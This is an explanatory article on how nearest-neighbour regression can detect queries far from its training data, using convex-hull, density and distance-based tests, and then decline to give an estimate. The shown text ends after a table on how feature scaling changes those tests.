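# How nearest-neighbour regression can detect queries far from its data and refuse to answer

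## Nearest-neighbour regression and what it means to be outside the data

Nearest-neighbour regression predicts a number from past examples. A program stores records, each pairing an input (say, a house's floor area and age) with a known value (the price it sold for). For a new input, called the query, the program finds the few records whose inputs are closest and averages their values. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea of predicting from the most similar past examples back to at least the 11th century.

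Nearest-neighbour regression returns a number for every query, even one that resembles none of the records. A program whose records cover only city flats will still estimate a price for a lighthouse, and that price will look like any other. To abstain, or return no estimate, the program needs to test whether the query lies outside the data. The literature uses "outside" in at least three senses, and the same query can be outside the data in one sense and inside it in another.

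### The algorithm and its choices

Take n records with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and values y₁, …, yₙ. To answer a query q, the program

1. computes the distance from q to each of the n inputs;
2. selects the k records with the smallest distances, where k is a whole number that the user fixes in advance;
3. returns the average of those k values.

The estimate for a query q is ŷ(q) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, where the sum runs over the k selected records. Training consists only of storing the records, and the method fits no equation to them.

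An invented dataset has eleven records with inputs x = 0, 1, 2, …, 10 and values y = x², and k is 3. For a query at x = 9, the nearest records are at 8, 9 and 10, so the estimate is (64 + 81 + 100)/3 = 81.67, while the true value is 81. The estimate is also 2/3 too high at every other whole number from 1 to 8, because the average of (x − 1)², x² and (x + 1)² is x² + 2/3. The method therefore does well among its records without using the formula y = x².

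The estimate depends heavily on k. With k = 1 the estimate at 9 would be exactly 81, but it would include any measurement error in that one neighbour's value. With k = 5 the neighbours include 6 and 7, because there are no records above 10, and the estimate drops to 66. With k = 11 every query gets the same answer, 35, the mean of all the values.

The user must also choose a distance for comparing inputs, each of which is made up of measurements called features. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two inputs' features. This is the Minkowski distance, (Σ |xⱼ − qⱼ|^p)^(1/p), with p = 2, where j runs over the features. Setting p = 1 gives the city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences.

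Any such distance adds up quantities in different units, so it depends on the units chosen. If one feature is floor area in square metres and another is the number of bedrooms, an extra bedroom counts only as much as an extra square metre. Switching the area to square feet cuts the relative weight of a bedroom by a factor of almost eleven, and different houses may become the nearest. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. This scaling is still a choice about which differences matter, and it also affects any distance-based test of whether a query is outside the data.

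A third choice is whether near neighbours should count for more than distant ones. A weighted version multiplies each neighbour's value yᵢ by a weight wᵢ, commonly the inverse of its distance from the query, and divides the sum by the total weight: ŷ(q) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ. At x = 8.8, where the true value is 77.44, equal weights give 81.67 again, while inverse-distance weights give 80.24. The program also needs a rule for ties. At x = 4.5, where the true value is 20.25, the records at 3 and 6 are equally far away. The estimate is 16.67 if the program takes the record at 3 as its third neighbour and 25.67 if it takes the one at 6.

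In the Python library scikit-learn, *KNeighborsRegressor* defaults to five neighbours, equal weights and Euclidean distance. The library also has a fixed-radius variant, which averages all the records within a given distance of the query. The source code in Debian's *Nearest Neighbor Regression* sets that distance to 1.0 by default. On the eleven records, a radius of 1 again gives 81.67 at x = 9. A radius of 0.4 finds no records at x = 4.5, and the average of no values is undefined, so the fixed-radius variant has a crude form of refusal. The k-nearest version has none, because it always finds k neighbours, even when they are very far away, as they are for any query far beyond x = 10.

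### Range and convex hull

Under the simplest definition, a query is outside the data if any of its features falls outside the range of that feature's values in the records. Chemists who predict the properties of molecules call the region where a model's predictions are reliable its "applicability domain". Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, call the range-based version a bounding box. The check takes very little computation, but it ignores any relation between the features. Suppose the records sit on a diagonal, at (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (10, 10). The query (0, 10) is within range on both features, yet its nearest record, (5, 5), is more than 7 units away.

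The convex hull fits more tightly. It is the smallest convex set that contains all the inputs: in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For the diagonal records it is just the line segment from (0, 0) to (10, 10), so (0, 10) falls outside. A query q lies in the hull exactly when there are weights λ₁, …, λₙ such that

- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,
- Σ λᵢ = 1, and
- Σ λᵢxᵢ = q.

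A query lies in the convex hull of the data if some weighted average of the inputs equals it. Finding such weights is a linear programme, a standard type of problem with linear equations and inequalities. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that the solver has nothing to optimise and only has to establish whether a solution exists. It can do this in polynomial time, whereas computing the faces of the hull is prohibitively hard when there are many features.

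In the running example, the query 8.8 passes with weight 0.2 on the record at 8 and 0.8 on the record at 9. It also passes with weight 0.12 on the record at 0 and 0.88 on the record at 10. The second solution shows a weakness of the test: the records used to accept a query can be as far from it as the data allow, because none of the three conditions depends on distance. For the same reason, the test has the advantage that rescaling the inputs, or applying any other invertible linear map to them, never changes the result.

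### Holes, and density as a definition

Deleting the records at 4, 5 and 6 from the example leaves both the range and the hull at 0 to 10, so a query at x = 5 is still well inside them. Its two nearest neighbours are now at 3 and 7, and the records at 2 and 8 tie for third, so the estimate is either 20.67 or 40.67, while the true value is 25. Data with several features has more room for such holes. If the records form a ring, their hull covers the whole disc, including the centre, which is farther from its nearest record than any other point inside the ring.

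*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) reports a comparison on eight case studies in which the hull overestimated the region where a model was valid, because it could not represent holes or separate clusters. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) note that empty areas are a particular problem when there are many correlated features. They suggest the third definition, that a query is outside the data when it lies where the density of records is low.

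Neighbour distances yield a simple estimate of that density. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, use

ρ(q) = (k − 1) / (M·V),

where M is the number of records and V is the volume of the ball around q that just reaches its kth nearest record. (They let k vary from query to query so as to make the estimate as accurate as possible.) If the kth neighbour is far away, V is large and the density low. In the example with the gap, where M = 8 and k = 3, the third neighbour of x = 9 is 1 unit away. The "ball" is an interval of length 2, and the density is 2/(8 × 2) = 0.125. At x = 5 the third neighbour is 3 units away and the density is 2/(8 × 6) = 0.042, a third as much.

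Scholbeck and colleagues describe a rule, due to the statistician Giles Hooker, for deciding when the density at a query is too low. It compares the density of the data, P, with the density U that the records would have if they were spread evenly over the whole range. The score is R = U/(U + P), and a query counts as extrapolation when R exceeds 0.5. With U = 0.1 for an even spread over 0 to 10, the query at 9 scores 0.44 and the query in the gap scores 0.71 (own calculation), so this rule detects the gap, which the hull did not.

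Density also distinguishes a query beside one stray record from a query beside a whole cluster. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that the two can look equally safe if the test uses only the hull or the distance between two points.

### The hull in high dimension

Because the hull covers holes in the data, it can include queries that are far from every record. With many features it makes the opposite error and excludes nearly every query, even ordinary ones. A query is outside the hull exactly when it lies further out than every record in some direction. A single feature has only two directions, up and down, and even a modest number of records will usually fall on both sides of a new query. A hundred features have an immense number of directions, most of which combine several features, and the query almost always lies furthest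 out in at least one of them.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) builds an argument on this fact. It defines a model as interpolating inside the hull and extrapolating outside it. Its main theorem concerns N records and one new point, all drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. The theorem states that, as d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull of the records tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 that threshold is roughly 10^13 records (own calculation).

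Only half of the theorem is right. Balestriero and colleagues credit it to *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988), but Bárány and Füredi proved something different there. They showed that, for up to about 2^(d/2) random points in a ball, every point is very probably a corner of their convex hull. If every point is a corner, none lies in the hull of the others, so a new point falls outside, and the "tends to 0" half follows. Beyond that threshold, at least one point stops being a corner, but a typical new point still falls outside the hull.

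Vastly more records are needed to bring a new point inside the hull. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi proved in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (2019) that when the number of records N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2), for a fixed positive number x, the hull's share of the ball's volume approaches e^(−x). For uniform points, that share is also the chance that a new point lands in the hull. At d = 100, a 50% chance requires more than 10^90 records, and 10^13 records give a chance below one in a trillion (own calculations).

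A ball is an unfavourable shape, but others are not much better. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, cite a threshold of about 2.14^d for points in a cube, or on the order of 10^33 at d = 100 (own calculation). They also prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, the number of records needed grows at least exponentially with d. Correcting the theorem therefore strengthens the conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues drew from it.

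Real data are not uniform in a ball, but even data that vary in only a few ways can have the same problem. Balestriero and colleagues simulated data lying on a single bent curve in d-dimensional space, and the number of records needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data, and a bent curve can need every dimension available. When they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

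They then turned to three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (a much larger photographic collection). Using either a patch from the centre of each image or a shrunken copy of the whole, they counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as the number of pixels rose and became negligible well before they reached the full image. Nor did it help much to replace pixels with the features that a trained neural network computes. From the 512 features of one such network they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random, with these results:

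| Share of test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000 training images) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (50,000 training images) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (1 million training images) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models are practically always extrapolating. They add that many of these models predict very well, so whether a query lies inside or outside the hull does not indicate how good the prediction will be, and the field needs a better geometric definition of extrapolation.

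One objection to the first conclusion is that a point can lie outside the hull and still be close to the data. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull of their training images. But on CIFAR-10 even the farthest was only about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. Random points would lie much further out. He therefore separates moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as asking a classifier of shoes to find tumours in a liver scan. Only this second kind of extrapolation is a reason to refuse to answer a query.

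The objection is sound, but distance from the hull is still the wrong measure for a nearest-neighbour program. The program averages the values of actual records, and the nearest point of the hull may lie in a region with no records. Yousefzadeh observed that a test image can be considerably farther from the closest training image than from the hull.

The best evidence on regression comes from Zeni and colleagues, who studied models that predict the energies of atomic configurations and the forces in them. They described each atom's surroundings by its principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Every test point was inside the hull when they used two components, and almost none were when they used 10 to 20. Yet the models reached their best accuracy only with enough components to leave most test points outside. Hull membership gave no information about the error, but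 the average error in the predicted forces was higher where the density of records around the test point was lower. This evidence has two limitations. First, the models were ridge regressions, a form of linear model, not nearest-neighbour averages. Second, the relation between density and error held for errors averaged over groups of test points, and its strength varied with the system and the choice of features. A recent review, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025), also notes the second limitation.

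Some researchers still defend the hull. Barbiero and colleagues examined 109 classification data sets and argued that, in most practical cases, a model is less reliable outside the hull than inside. But they grant that a query just outside the hull and close to records may get a better prediction than one inside it where records are sparse. They also show that the hull becomes useless once features outnumber records, because the records then lie in a flat subspace that a new point will almost surely miss.

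For nearest-neighbour regression, density seems a better criterion than the convex hull. An average of neighbours is informative only if the neighbours are close, and density measures that directly. The covered region is then the part of the input space where records are dense enough to support an estimate, and extrapolation means estimating a value outside that region, whether or not the query is inside the hull. Density is harder to use with many features, because distances become nearly equal, but it is still the relevant thing to measure.

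### Two reasons to refuse

Lying outside the covered region is not the only reason to refuse a query. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to answer. Such a model returns either its ordinary prediction or the symbol ∅, which stands for a rejection. Ideally, a regression model would reject exactly those queries on which its error would exceed some tolerance. The error isn't known in advance, so the model has to rely on signs that the error may be large, which the survey sorts into two kinds.

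Novelty rejection means refusing a query because it is too unlike the records. A query may be this unusual because the records never included such a case, a sensor broke, conditions have drifted since the data were collected, or an adversary designed the input to mislead.

Ambiguity rejection means refusing a query because the model cannot recover the right relation between inputs and values in that region, even though it has records there. Hendrickx and colleagues give two causes. The first is noise, where values vary widely for nearly identical inputs, perhaps because an important feature is missing. The second is that the model has the wrong form to follow the true relation, and the excess of two thirds in the running example is a harmless case of this. Noise is the more serious cause for an average of neighbours, and in a narrower sense ambiguity rejection means refusing because of noise.

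Distant neighbours and scattered values can occur separately. Suppose a faulty instrument had recorded the values at 8, 9 and 10 as 20, 81 and 160. A query at 9 would have neighbours just as close as before, so no distance test could detect a problem, but the scatter of the values would be a reason to doubt the estimate. In the example with the gap, the values are exact, and the query at 5 fails only because its neighbours are too far away. The remedies also differ. New records at 4, 5 and 6 would bring the estimate at 5 back to 25.67. More readings from the faulty instrument might make the average near 9 more stable, but they would not make the next single reading easier to predict.

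## Why averaging neighbours cannot extrapolate

A query in a gap between records has distant neighbours, but they lie on both sides of it. Beyond the last record, all the neighbours lie on one side, and averaging their values cannot continue the trend. The estimate stays within the range of the recorded values, and far enough out it stops changing.

### The estimate stays within the recorded values

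Every version of the method described so far, plain or weighted, computes ŷ(q) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. Records that are not among the neighbours have weight 0.

Let M be the largest recorded value. Since yᵢ ≤ M and wᵢ ≥ 0, wᵢyᵢ ≤ wᵢM for every record. Adding these inequalities gives

ŷ(q) ≤ M Σ wᵢ = M.

The same argument with the smallest recorded value, m, gives ŷ(q) ≥ m. The proof does not depend on the query's position, so it holds for every query.

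In the running example, the values range from 0 to 100. The true value at x = 11 is 121, which no average of those values can reach, whatever k and non-negative weights are used. With k = 3 and equal weights, the highest possible estimate is 81.67, the average of the three largest values. The estimate is therefore too low even at x = 10, which is still within the data and has a true value of 100.

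Random forests average the outputs of many decision trees. Chen and Shah show that a forest is a weighted neighbour average with a learned distance, so the proof also covers forests. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (Hsieh, 2020) describes forests as giving a "somewhat unrealistic constant output" beyond the training data.

### Far from the data the estimate stops changing

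Let the query move away from a point a in a fixed direction u, a vector of length 1, so that q(t) = a + tu. Its squared Euclidean distance to the record at xᵢ is

|q(t) − xᵢ|² = t² + 2t u·(a − xᵢ) + |a − xᵢ|².

Subtracting the same expression for another record, xⱼ, removes the t² and leaves

|q(t) − xᵢ|² − |q(t) − xⱼ|² = 2t u·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + a constant.

This difference is linear in t, so it changes sign at most once, and the two records swap places in the order of nearness at most once. With n records there are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so beyond some t there are no more swaps. From there on, the k nearest records stay the same, provided the program breaks ties consistently, and the plain average of their values is constant. These are the records furthest in the direction u.

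As x increases in the running example, the neighbours change for the last time at x = 8.5, where the record at 10 replaces the record at 7. Every query above 8.5 gets the estimate 81.67. Every query below 1.5 gets 1.67, although the true value at x = −20 is 400. With inverse-distance weights, the estimate still approaches 81.67 as x increases. It is 82.76 at x = 20 and 81.68 at x = 1000, because the neighbours of a faraway query are all at nearly the same distance and get nearly equal weights.

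| Query | Neighbours | Estimate | Standard deviation of neighbours' values | Mean distance to neighbours | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8, 9, 10 | 81.67 | 14.7 | 0.67 | 81 |
| 20 | 8, 9, 10 | 81.67 | 14.7 | 11 | 400 |
| 1000 | 8, 9, 10 | 81.67 | 14.7 | 991 | 1,000,000 |

The estimate is nearly right at 9 and wrong by a factor of more than 12,000 at 1000. The program averages the same numbers, 64, 81 and 100, for all three queries, so any check that uses only those numbers, including a refusal rule based on their spread, gives the same result for all three. The distances to the neighbours do differ, but the program uses them only to select the neighbours, not to compute the plain average.

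Chen and Shah mention that Alhazen, the medieval scholar who described the nearest-neighbour method in his *Book of Optics*, also allowed for the remedy of rejecting an object too different from all the known ones.

### How the error grows with distance

How far away is too far depends on how fast the true function changes. Call that function f, and let each recorded value be yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where eᵢ is noise. Suppose that f has slope at most L, meaning that |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L·d(a, b) for any two inputs a and b, where d is the distance between them. The error of the plain average splits into two parts:

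ŷ(q) − f(q) = (1/k) Σ [f(xᵢ) − f(q)] + (1/k) Σ eᵢ.

No bracket is larger in size than L·d(xᵢ, q). Writing D for the mean distance from the query to its k neighbours and E for the average of their noise terms,

|ŷ(q) − f(q)| ≤ L·D + |E|.

If the noise terms are independent with standard deviation σ, then E has standard deviation σ/√k wherever the query is, so only the bias, the other part of the error, can grow with the query's distance from the data.

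Between 0 and 10, the slope of x² is at most 20, so L = 20. The error bound is L times the mean distance to the neighbours. At x = 9 it is 20 × 0.67 = 13.3, well above the actual error of 0.67. At x = 20 it is 20 × 11 = 220, but the actual error is 318. The bound fails there because the slope keeps rising beyond the data and reaches 40 at x = 20. With L = 40, the bound is 440 and holds.

Chen and Shah use this reasoning in reverse. They fix a tolerance ε for the error, allow half of it for noise and half for bias, and ask how close the neighbours must be to keep the bias within its half. The answer is a critical distance,

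h* = ε/(2L).

If all k neighbours are within h* of the query, the bias is at most ε/2. With L = 20 and a tolerance of ε = 40, h* is 1. The query at 9 passes, since its neighbours are 0, 1 and 1 away. The query at 20 fails, since its nearest neighbour is 10 away. With a tolerance of 10, h* shrinks to 0.25 and the query at 9 also fails, because the records are too sparse for that accuracy. The method also allows functions for which |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ C·d(a, b)^α, and then h* = (ε/2C)^(1/α).

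The critical distance depends on neither k nor the number of records, but both matter for whether enough neighbours fall within it. Let p be the probability that a newly drawn record lands within h* of the query. Chen and Shah prove that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of records n and the number of neighbours k satisfy

- n ≥ (8/p) ln(2/δ), and
- 2(M − m)²/ε² × ln(4/δ) ≤ k ≤ np/2,

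where all possible values lie between m and M. For values between 0 and 100, a tolerance of 40 and δ = 0.05, k must be at least 55 (own calculation). The eleven exact records of the running example get by with three neighbours only because they contain no noise to average out.

These conditions depend on the query's position through p. If records only ever come from between 0 and 10, then p = 0 for a query at 20, and no number of records is enough. Chen and Shah therefore limit the theorem to the support of the data, which is the set of points around which every ball, however small, has a positive probability of containing a record.

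Even when a query is in the support, the theorem can require a very large number of records. A normal distribution has the whole line as its support, but for a query six standard deviations from the mean, with h* equal to one standard deviation and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 100 million records (own calculation).

Chen and Shah also bound the average error over random queries. They divide the input space into a region where records are likely enough to land near a query and a second region where they assume the worst possible error. The average stays small because queries drawn from the same distribution as the records seldom land in the second region. Queries drawn from a different distribution may land there often, so the bound does not apply to them.

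### Why the records cannot supply the slope

If L were known, the method could refuse any query beyond the critical distance. But the steepest slope between any two records gives only a lower limit on L, because the function might be steeper between records. In the running example, this limit is 19 (between 9 and 10). Chen and Shah acknowledge that such smoothness constants are usually hard to estimate for real data.

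The records do not limit the slope outside the data. For any number c, the function that equals x² up to x = 10 and x² + c(x − 10)³ beyond it fits all eleven records exactly, with no jump or kink at 10. At x = 20 it equals 400 + 1000c, which can be any number. Adding more records between 0 and 10 would not rule out any value of c.

### Neighbour methods that do extrapolate

An average with non-negative weights cannot extrapolate, but a small change to the method removes this limit. The program can fit a straight line to the neighbours' values by least squares, instead of averaging them, and use the line's value at the query. For the neighbours 8, 9 and 10, the line is 81.67 + 18(x − 9), which gives 81.67 at x = 9, 279.67 at x = 20 and about 17,920 at x = 1000. The last two predictions are closer to the true values than 81.67 is, but still far too low.

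This local linear estimate is also a weighted sum of the neighbours' values with weights that add up to 1, but at x = 20 the weights on the records at 8, 9 and 10 are −5.17, 0.33 and 5.83. The negative weight lets the estimate leave the range of the recorded values. Large weights of opposite sign also magnify noise. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the noise in a plain average of the three has standard deviation 0.58 at any distance from the query. In the local linear estimate, it is 7.8 at x = 20 and about 700 at x = 1000.

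R's standard function for local regression, *loess*, could continue its fit in this way, but according to R Documentation's *predict.loess*, by default it returns a missing value for any query outside the box that encloses the data.

By contrast, the nearest-neighbour function in the R package NPRED, which draws on methods for simulating streamflow, extrapolates unless the user turns the option off. The code in *R/knn.R* computes the covariance between the values and each feature over all the records, multiplies it by each neighbour's displacement from the query, and adds the result to that neighbour's value before averaging. This assumes that a single linear trend holds everywhere.

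The size of that trend depends on the units of the input, because the code measures the displacement in standard deviations but computes the covariance in the original units. On the running example with k = 3 and the other settings at their defaults, the estimate at x = 20 is 436. If the user first divides x by its standard deviation, the estimate is 197 (own calculations from the code). The estimate of 436 is close to 400 only by luck, since the same settings give about 33,000 at x = 1000.

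Forecasters can avoid fitting a slope by averaging changes instead of levels. Suppose a series runs 1, 2, …, 8 and the program predicts each number from the two before it, with k = 2. Averaging levels gives a forecast of 7.5 for the ninth number. If the program instead subtracts the mean of each input pair from the number that follows, the difference is always 1.5. Adding 1.5 to 7.5, the mean of the last pair, gives the correct forecast, 9. This works only if the series keeps changing at new levels as it did at old ones.

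Other methods make the assumption on a different scale. *Progression* (2024) describes a method that transforms the data to follow a Laplace distribution and then fits a local line with weights from a random forest. Beyond the largest record, the estimate continues in a straight line on the transformed scale, so its shape in the original units depends on the transformation.

Some evidence suggests that a straight line is a reasonable default for extrapolation. Hsieh trained neural networks on six environmental datasets, including river flow, rainfall and air pollution, and marked test inputs as outliers if they lay unusually far from the centre of the training data. The networks generally beat linear regression on ordinary inputs but often did worse on outliers. Replacing their output for outliers with a linear continuation of the fitted function made very poor predictions rarer and tended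 to beat both the unmodified networks and linear regression.

Such inputs can be common. For one river, about 13% of the inputs after the 1985–1989 training period (991 of 7,834) were outliers. Hsieh advises screening for them and then either using a linear prediction or warning that no reliable prediction is available.

### What can be inferred outside the data

Extending the function in a straight line is one guess among many. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, work out which values outside the support are possible under a weaker, explicit assumption. As in the example with c, the distribution of the data does not determine the function outside the support, however many records there are. Ordinary smoothness is enough to estimate the function inside the support, but inference outside it requires a further assumption.

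They assume that the function behaves no more extremely outside the support than inside it. The user chooses a derivative order, such as 1 for the slope or 2 for the rate at which the slope changes. In every direction, the derivative of that order must stay everywhere between the lowest and highest values it takes within the support.

Under this assumption, any point x₀ in the support gives a lower and an upper limit on the function's value at a query. At order 1, the function changes from f(x₀) at a rate between its smallest and largest slopes inside the data. Higher orders use the same idea with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Pfister and Bühlmann take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all x₀. They prove that every function that matches the data and satisfies the assumption lies between these two bounds.

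Suppose x² is known exactly between 0 and 10, where its slope runs from 0 to 20. If the slope stays in that range beyond 10, as order 1 assumes, the value at x = 20 must lie between 100 and 100 + 20 × 10 = 300. The true value is 400, because the slope of x² keeps rising. Order 2 uses the second derivative, which is 2 everywhere, so the lower and upper bounds are both exactly 400 at x = 20 and exactly 1,000,000 at x = 1000 (own calculations).

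Order 2 predicts best here only because the true function is x². If the function had continued beyond 10 along its tangent, 20x − 100, its value at 20 would be 300, and order 1 would be right instead of order 2. The records are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to decide between the two orders.

Pfister and Bühlmann prove that, if the assumption holds, the midpoint between the bounds has the smallest worst-case expected squared error of any single prediction. At order 1, the midpoint at x = 20 is 200. The neighbour average is 81.67, which is below the lower bound of 100.

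The program has to estimate the derivatives from noisy records. It cannot get useful derivatives directly from a plain neighbour average, which is flat except where it jumps when the set of neighbours changes. Pfister and Bühlmann fit smooth local polynomials to a model's estimates at the records and differentiate those polynomials. Their procedure can therefore be added to any regression method, including nearest neighbours, but with several features their implementation is limited to order 1.

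Pfister and Bühlmann also use the gap between the bounds, divided by the typical size of the noise, as a score for extrapolation. The score can identify distant queries that are still predictable. If the function depends on only one feature, a query can be far from every record in the other features and still have a well-determined value. In simulations with 1,600 records, half the test points lay outside the support. When they accepted points in order of distance to the nearest record, the error rose sharply after about 50% of them, compared with about 75% when they used their score. The comparison favours the score because they generated functions that satisfied the assumption behind the bounds.

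They also tested prediction intervals on two real datasets, covering the foliage mass of trees and the age of abalone, a shellfish. They divided each dataset into eight blocks by size and predicted each block from the other seven. On some blocks, standard 80% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time. Intervals widened by the extrapolation bounds avoided this problem but were somewhat too wide.

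This is encouraging for those two datasets, but Pfister and Bühlmann concede that any guarantee outside the support must rest on "uncheckable conditions". The reason to accept such a condition must come from outside the data, for example from a physical law or a known seasonal cycle. A nearest-neighbour program usually includes no such knowledge, and without it there is no basis for an estimate at x = 20.

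## Tests based on distance to the neighbours

In the running example, the estimate is 81.67 at x = 9, 20 and 1000, but the neighbours are much farther away at 20 and 1000. A distance test turns such distances into a score, and the program refuses any query whose score passes a cut-off. For the eleven records and k = 3, six common scores come out as follows (own calculations):

| Score | x = 9 | x = 20 | x = 1000 |
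|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest record | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| Distance to the third neighbour | 1 | 12 | 992 |
| Mean distance to the three neighbours | 0.67 | 11 | 991 |
| Number of records within a radius of 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the mean | 1.2 | 4.5 | 300 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | 1.01 | 4.77 | 430 |

All six scores separate 9 from 20. They give conflicting results when the data contain stray records, gaps, features in different units or clusters of unequal density.

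### Scores from the nearest records

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest record, but one stray record can make this score low even when the other neighbours are far away. Suppose we add a record at 20 with the value 400 to the example. A query at 20 then has a nearest distance of 0, but its other two neighbours are at 9 and 10. The estimate is 193.67, less than half the true value.

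Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim (2000), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, instead use dₖ(q), the distance from q to its kth nearest neighbour. They rank the points of a dataset by this distance and call the top few outliers. A refusal rule replaces the ranking with a cut-off. With the stray record in place, d₃(20) is 11, so the query still stands out. Using the same k for the test and the estimate makes sense because dₖ(q) is then the distance to the farthest record in the average. If this distance is no larger than Chen and Shah's critical distance h*, all the neighbours are close enough.

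The kth-neighbour distance ignores the closer neighbours, as Bay and Schwabacher point out in *Mining Distance Based Outliers in Near Linear Time with Randomization*. Neighbours at distances 0, 0 and 12 give the same score as three neighbours at 12, although the mean distance is 4 in the first case and 12 in the second. The mean distance is also the D in the error bound L·D, so it is the more natural score when the prediction is an average of the neighbours.

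Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat the two scores as members of one family,

s(q) = ((1/k) Σ d(xᵢ, q)^a)^(1/a),

where the sum runs over the k neighbours. Setting a = 1 gives the mean distance, and as a grows the score approaches the kth-neighbour distance. Moving the query changes any of these scores by at most the distance moved. Two nearly identical queries therefore get nearly identical scores, even if their estimates differ because one neighbour has replaced another.

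A fourth score counts the records within a fixed radius r of the query. Knorr and Ng use this kind of count to define an outlier as a point with too few others within the radius. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted to replace that definition, objecting that the user may have to find a suitable radius by trial and error and that it does not rank the outliers. In the table, for example, the count is 0 at both 20 and 1000. For a yes-or-no decision, however, the count and the kth-neighbour distance are interchangeable, because fewer than k records lie within r exactly when dₖ(q) > r.

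The same is true of the density estimate ρ(q) = (k − 1)/(M·V). The volume V is proportional to dₖ(q) raised to the power of the number of features. With k fixed, the density therefore falls as the kth-neighbour distance grows, and any cut-off on one corresponds to a cut-off on the other.

These scores add almost no computation to a query, because the program has to find the neighbours anyway. Scoring the records themselves takes more, but the user needs those scores to learn what is normal. Comparing every pair among 5 million records takes more than 10^13 distance computations (own calculation). Tree-shaped indexes can speed up the search, but mainly when there are few features. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) found that their index worked very well with 2 or 5 features, but its performance degenerated with 10 or 20.

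Bay and Schwabacher's program avoids most of the comparisons when only the most extreme records matter. It compares each record with the others in random order, and drops the record once it finds k neighbours close enough to rule it out. If a random record lies that close with probability p, this takes about k/p comparisons, however large the dataset is. On six datasets with up to 5 million records, the running time grew roughly as n^1.13 to n^1.32 instead of n². Bay and Schwabacher looked for only the 30 most extreme records, but setting a cut-off at the 99th percentile would require finding the top 1%. Scoring a random sample of the records against all the others is a simpler way to estimate such a percentile.

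### Distance to the mean

The Mahalanobis distance compares the query with the records' mean μ and covariance matrix C, which describes how the features vary together:

D(q) = √((q − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (q − μ)).

With one feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the query and the mean. With several, a difference from the mean in a direction where the records vary little adds more to the distance than an equal difference in a direction where they vary a lot. Grasselli and colleagues illustrate this with a point at the same Euclidean distance from a widely spread training set and a compact one. Its Mahalanobis distance from the compact set is more than three times its distance from the spread-out set.

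The program computes μ and C⁻¹ once and can then score a query without searching the records. If there are at least as many features as records, C has no inverse and the score is undefined.

Hsieh used this score to find outliers in his environmental data. To count as an outlier, a test input had to score above the 99th percentile of the training inputs' own distances and lie farther from the centre of the training data than its nearest training input did. He repeated the analysis with the 95th percentile, which about 5% of test inputs should exceed if conditions stay the same. For the Stave River in British Columbia, 23.4% of test inputs exceeded it when the training data came from 1985–1989, but only 8.1% when they came from 2007–2011. Accumulated snow reached the equivalent of 231 mm of water in the later years, compared with a maximum of 64 mm in the 1985–1989 data.

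The Mahalanobis distance describes the records as a single ellipse-shaped cloud, so it cannot represent gaps in them. In the example without the records at 4, 5 and 6, the mean is exactly 5. A query at 5, in the middle of the gap, therefore scores 0, the best possible score, even though its third-neighbour distance is 3, compared with 1 for the query at 9. Hsieh also warns that the score may work poorly on data that are not normally distributed.

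### How scaling changes the verdict

A change of units can reverse a refusal. Take five invented homes with floor areas of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 square metres and 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 bedrooms. One query is a home of 100 square metres with eight bedrooms, which is very odd. Another is a home of 130 square metres with four bedrooms, which is only slightly larger than the largest record. With k = 3, the scores are (own calculations):

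| Score | 100 m², 8 bedrooms | 130 m², 4 bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Third-neighbour distance, original units | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Third-neighbour distance, each feature divided by its standard deviation | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 15.8 | 2.0 |

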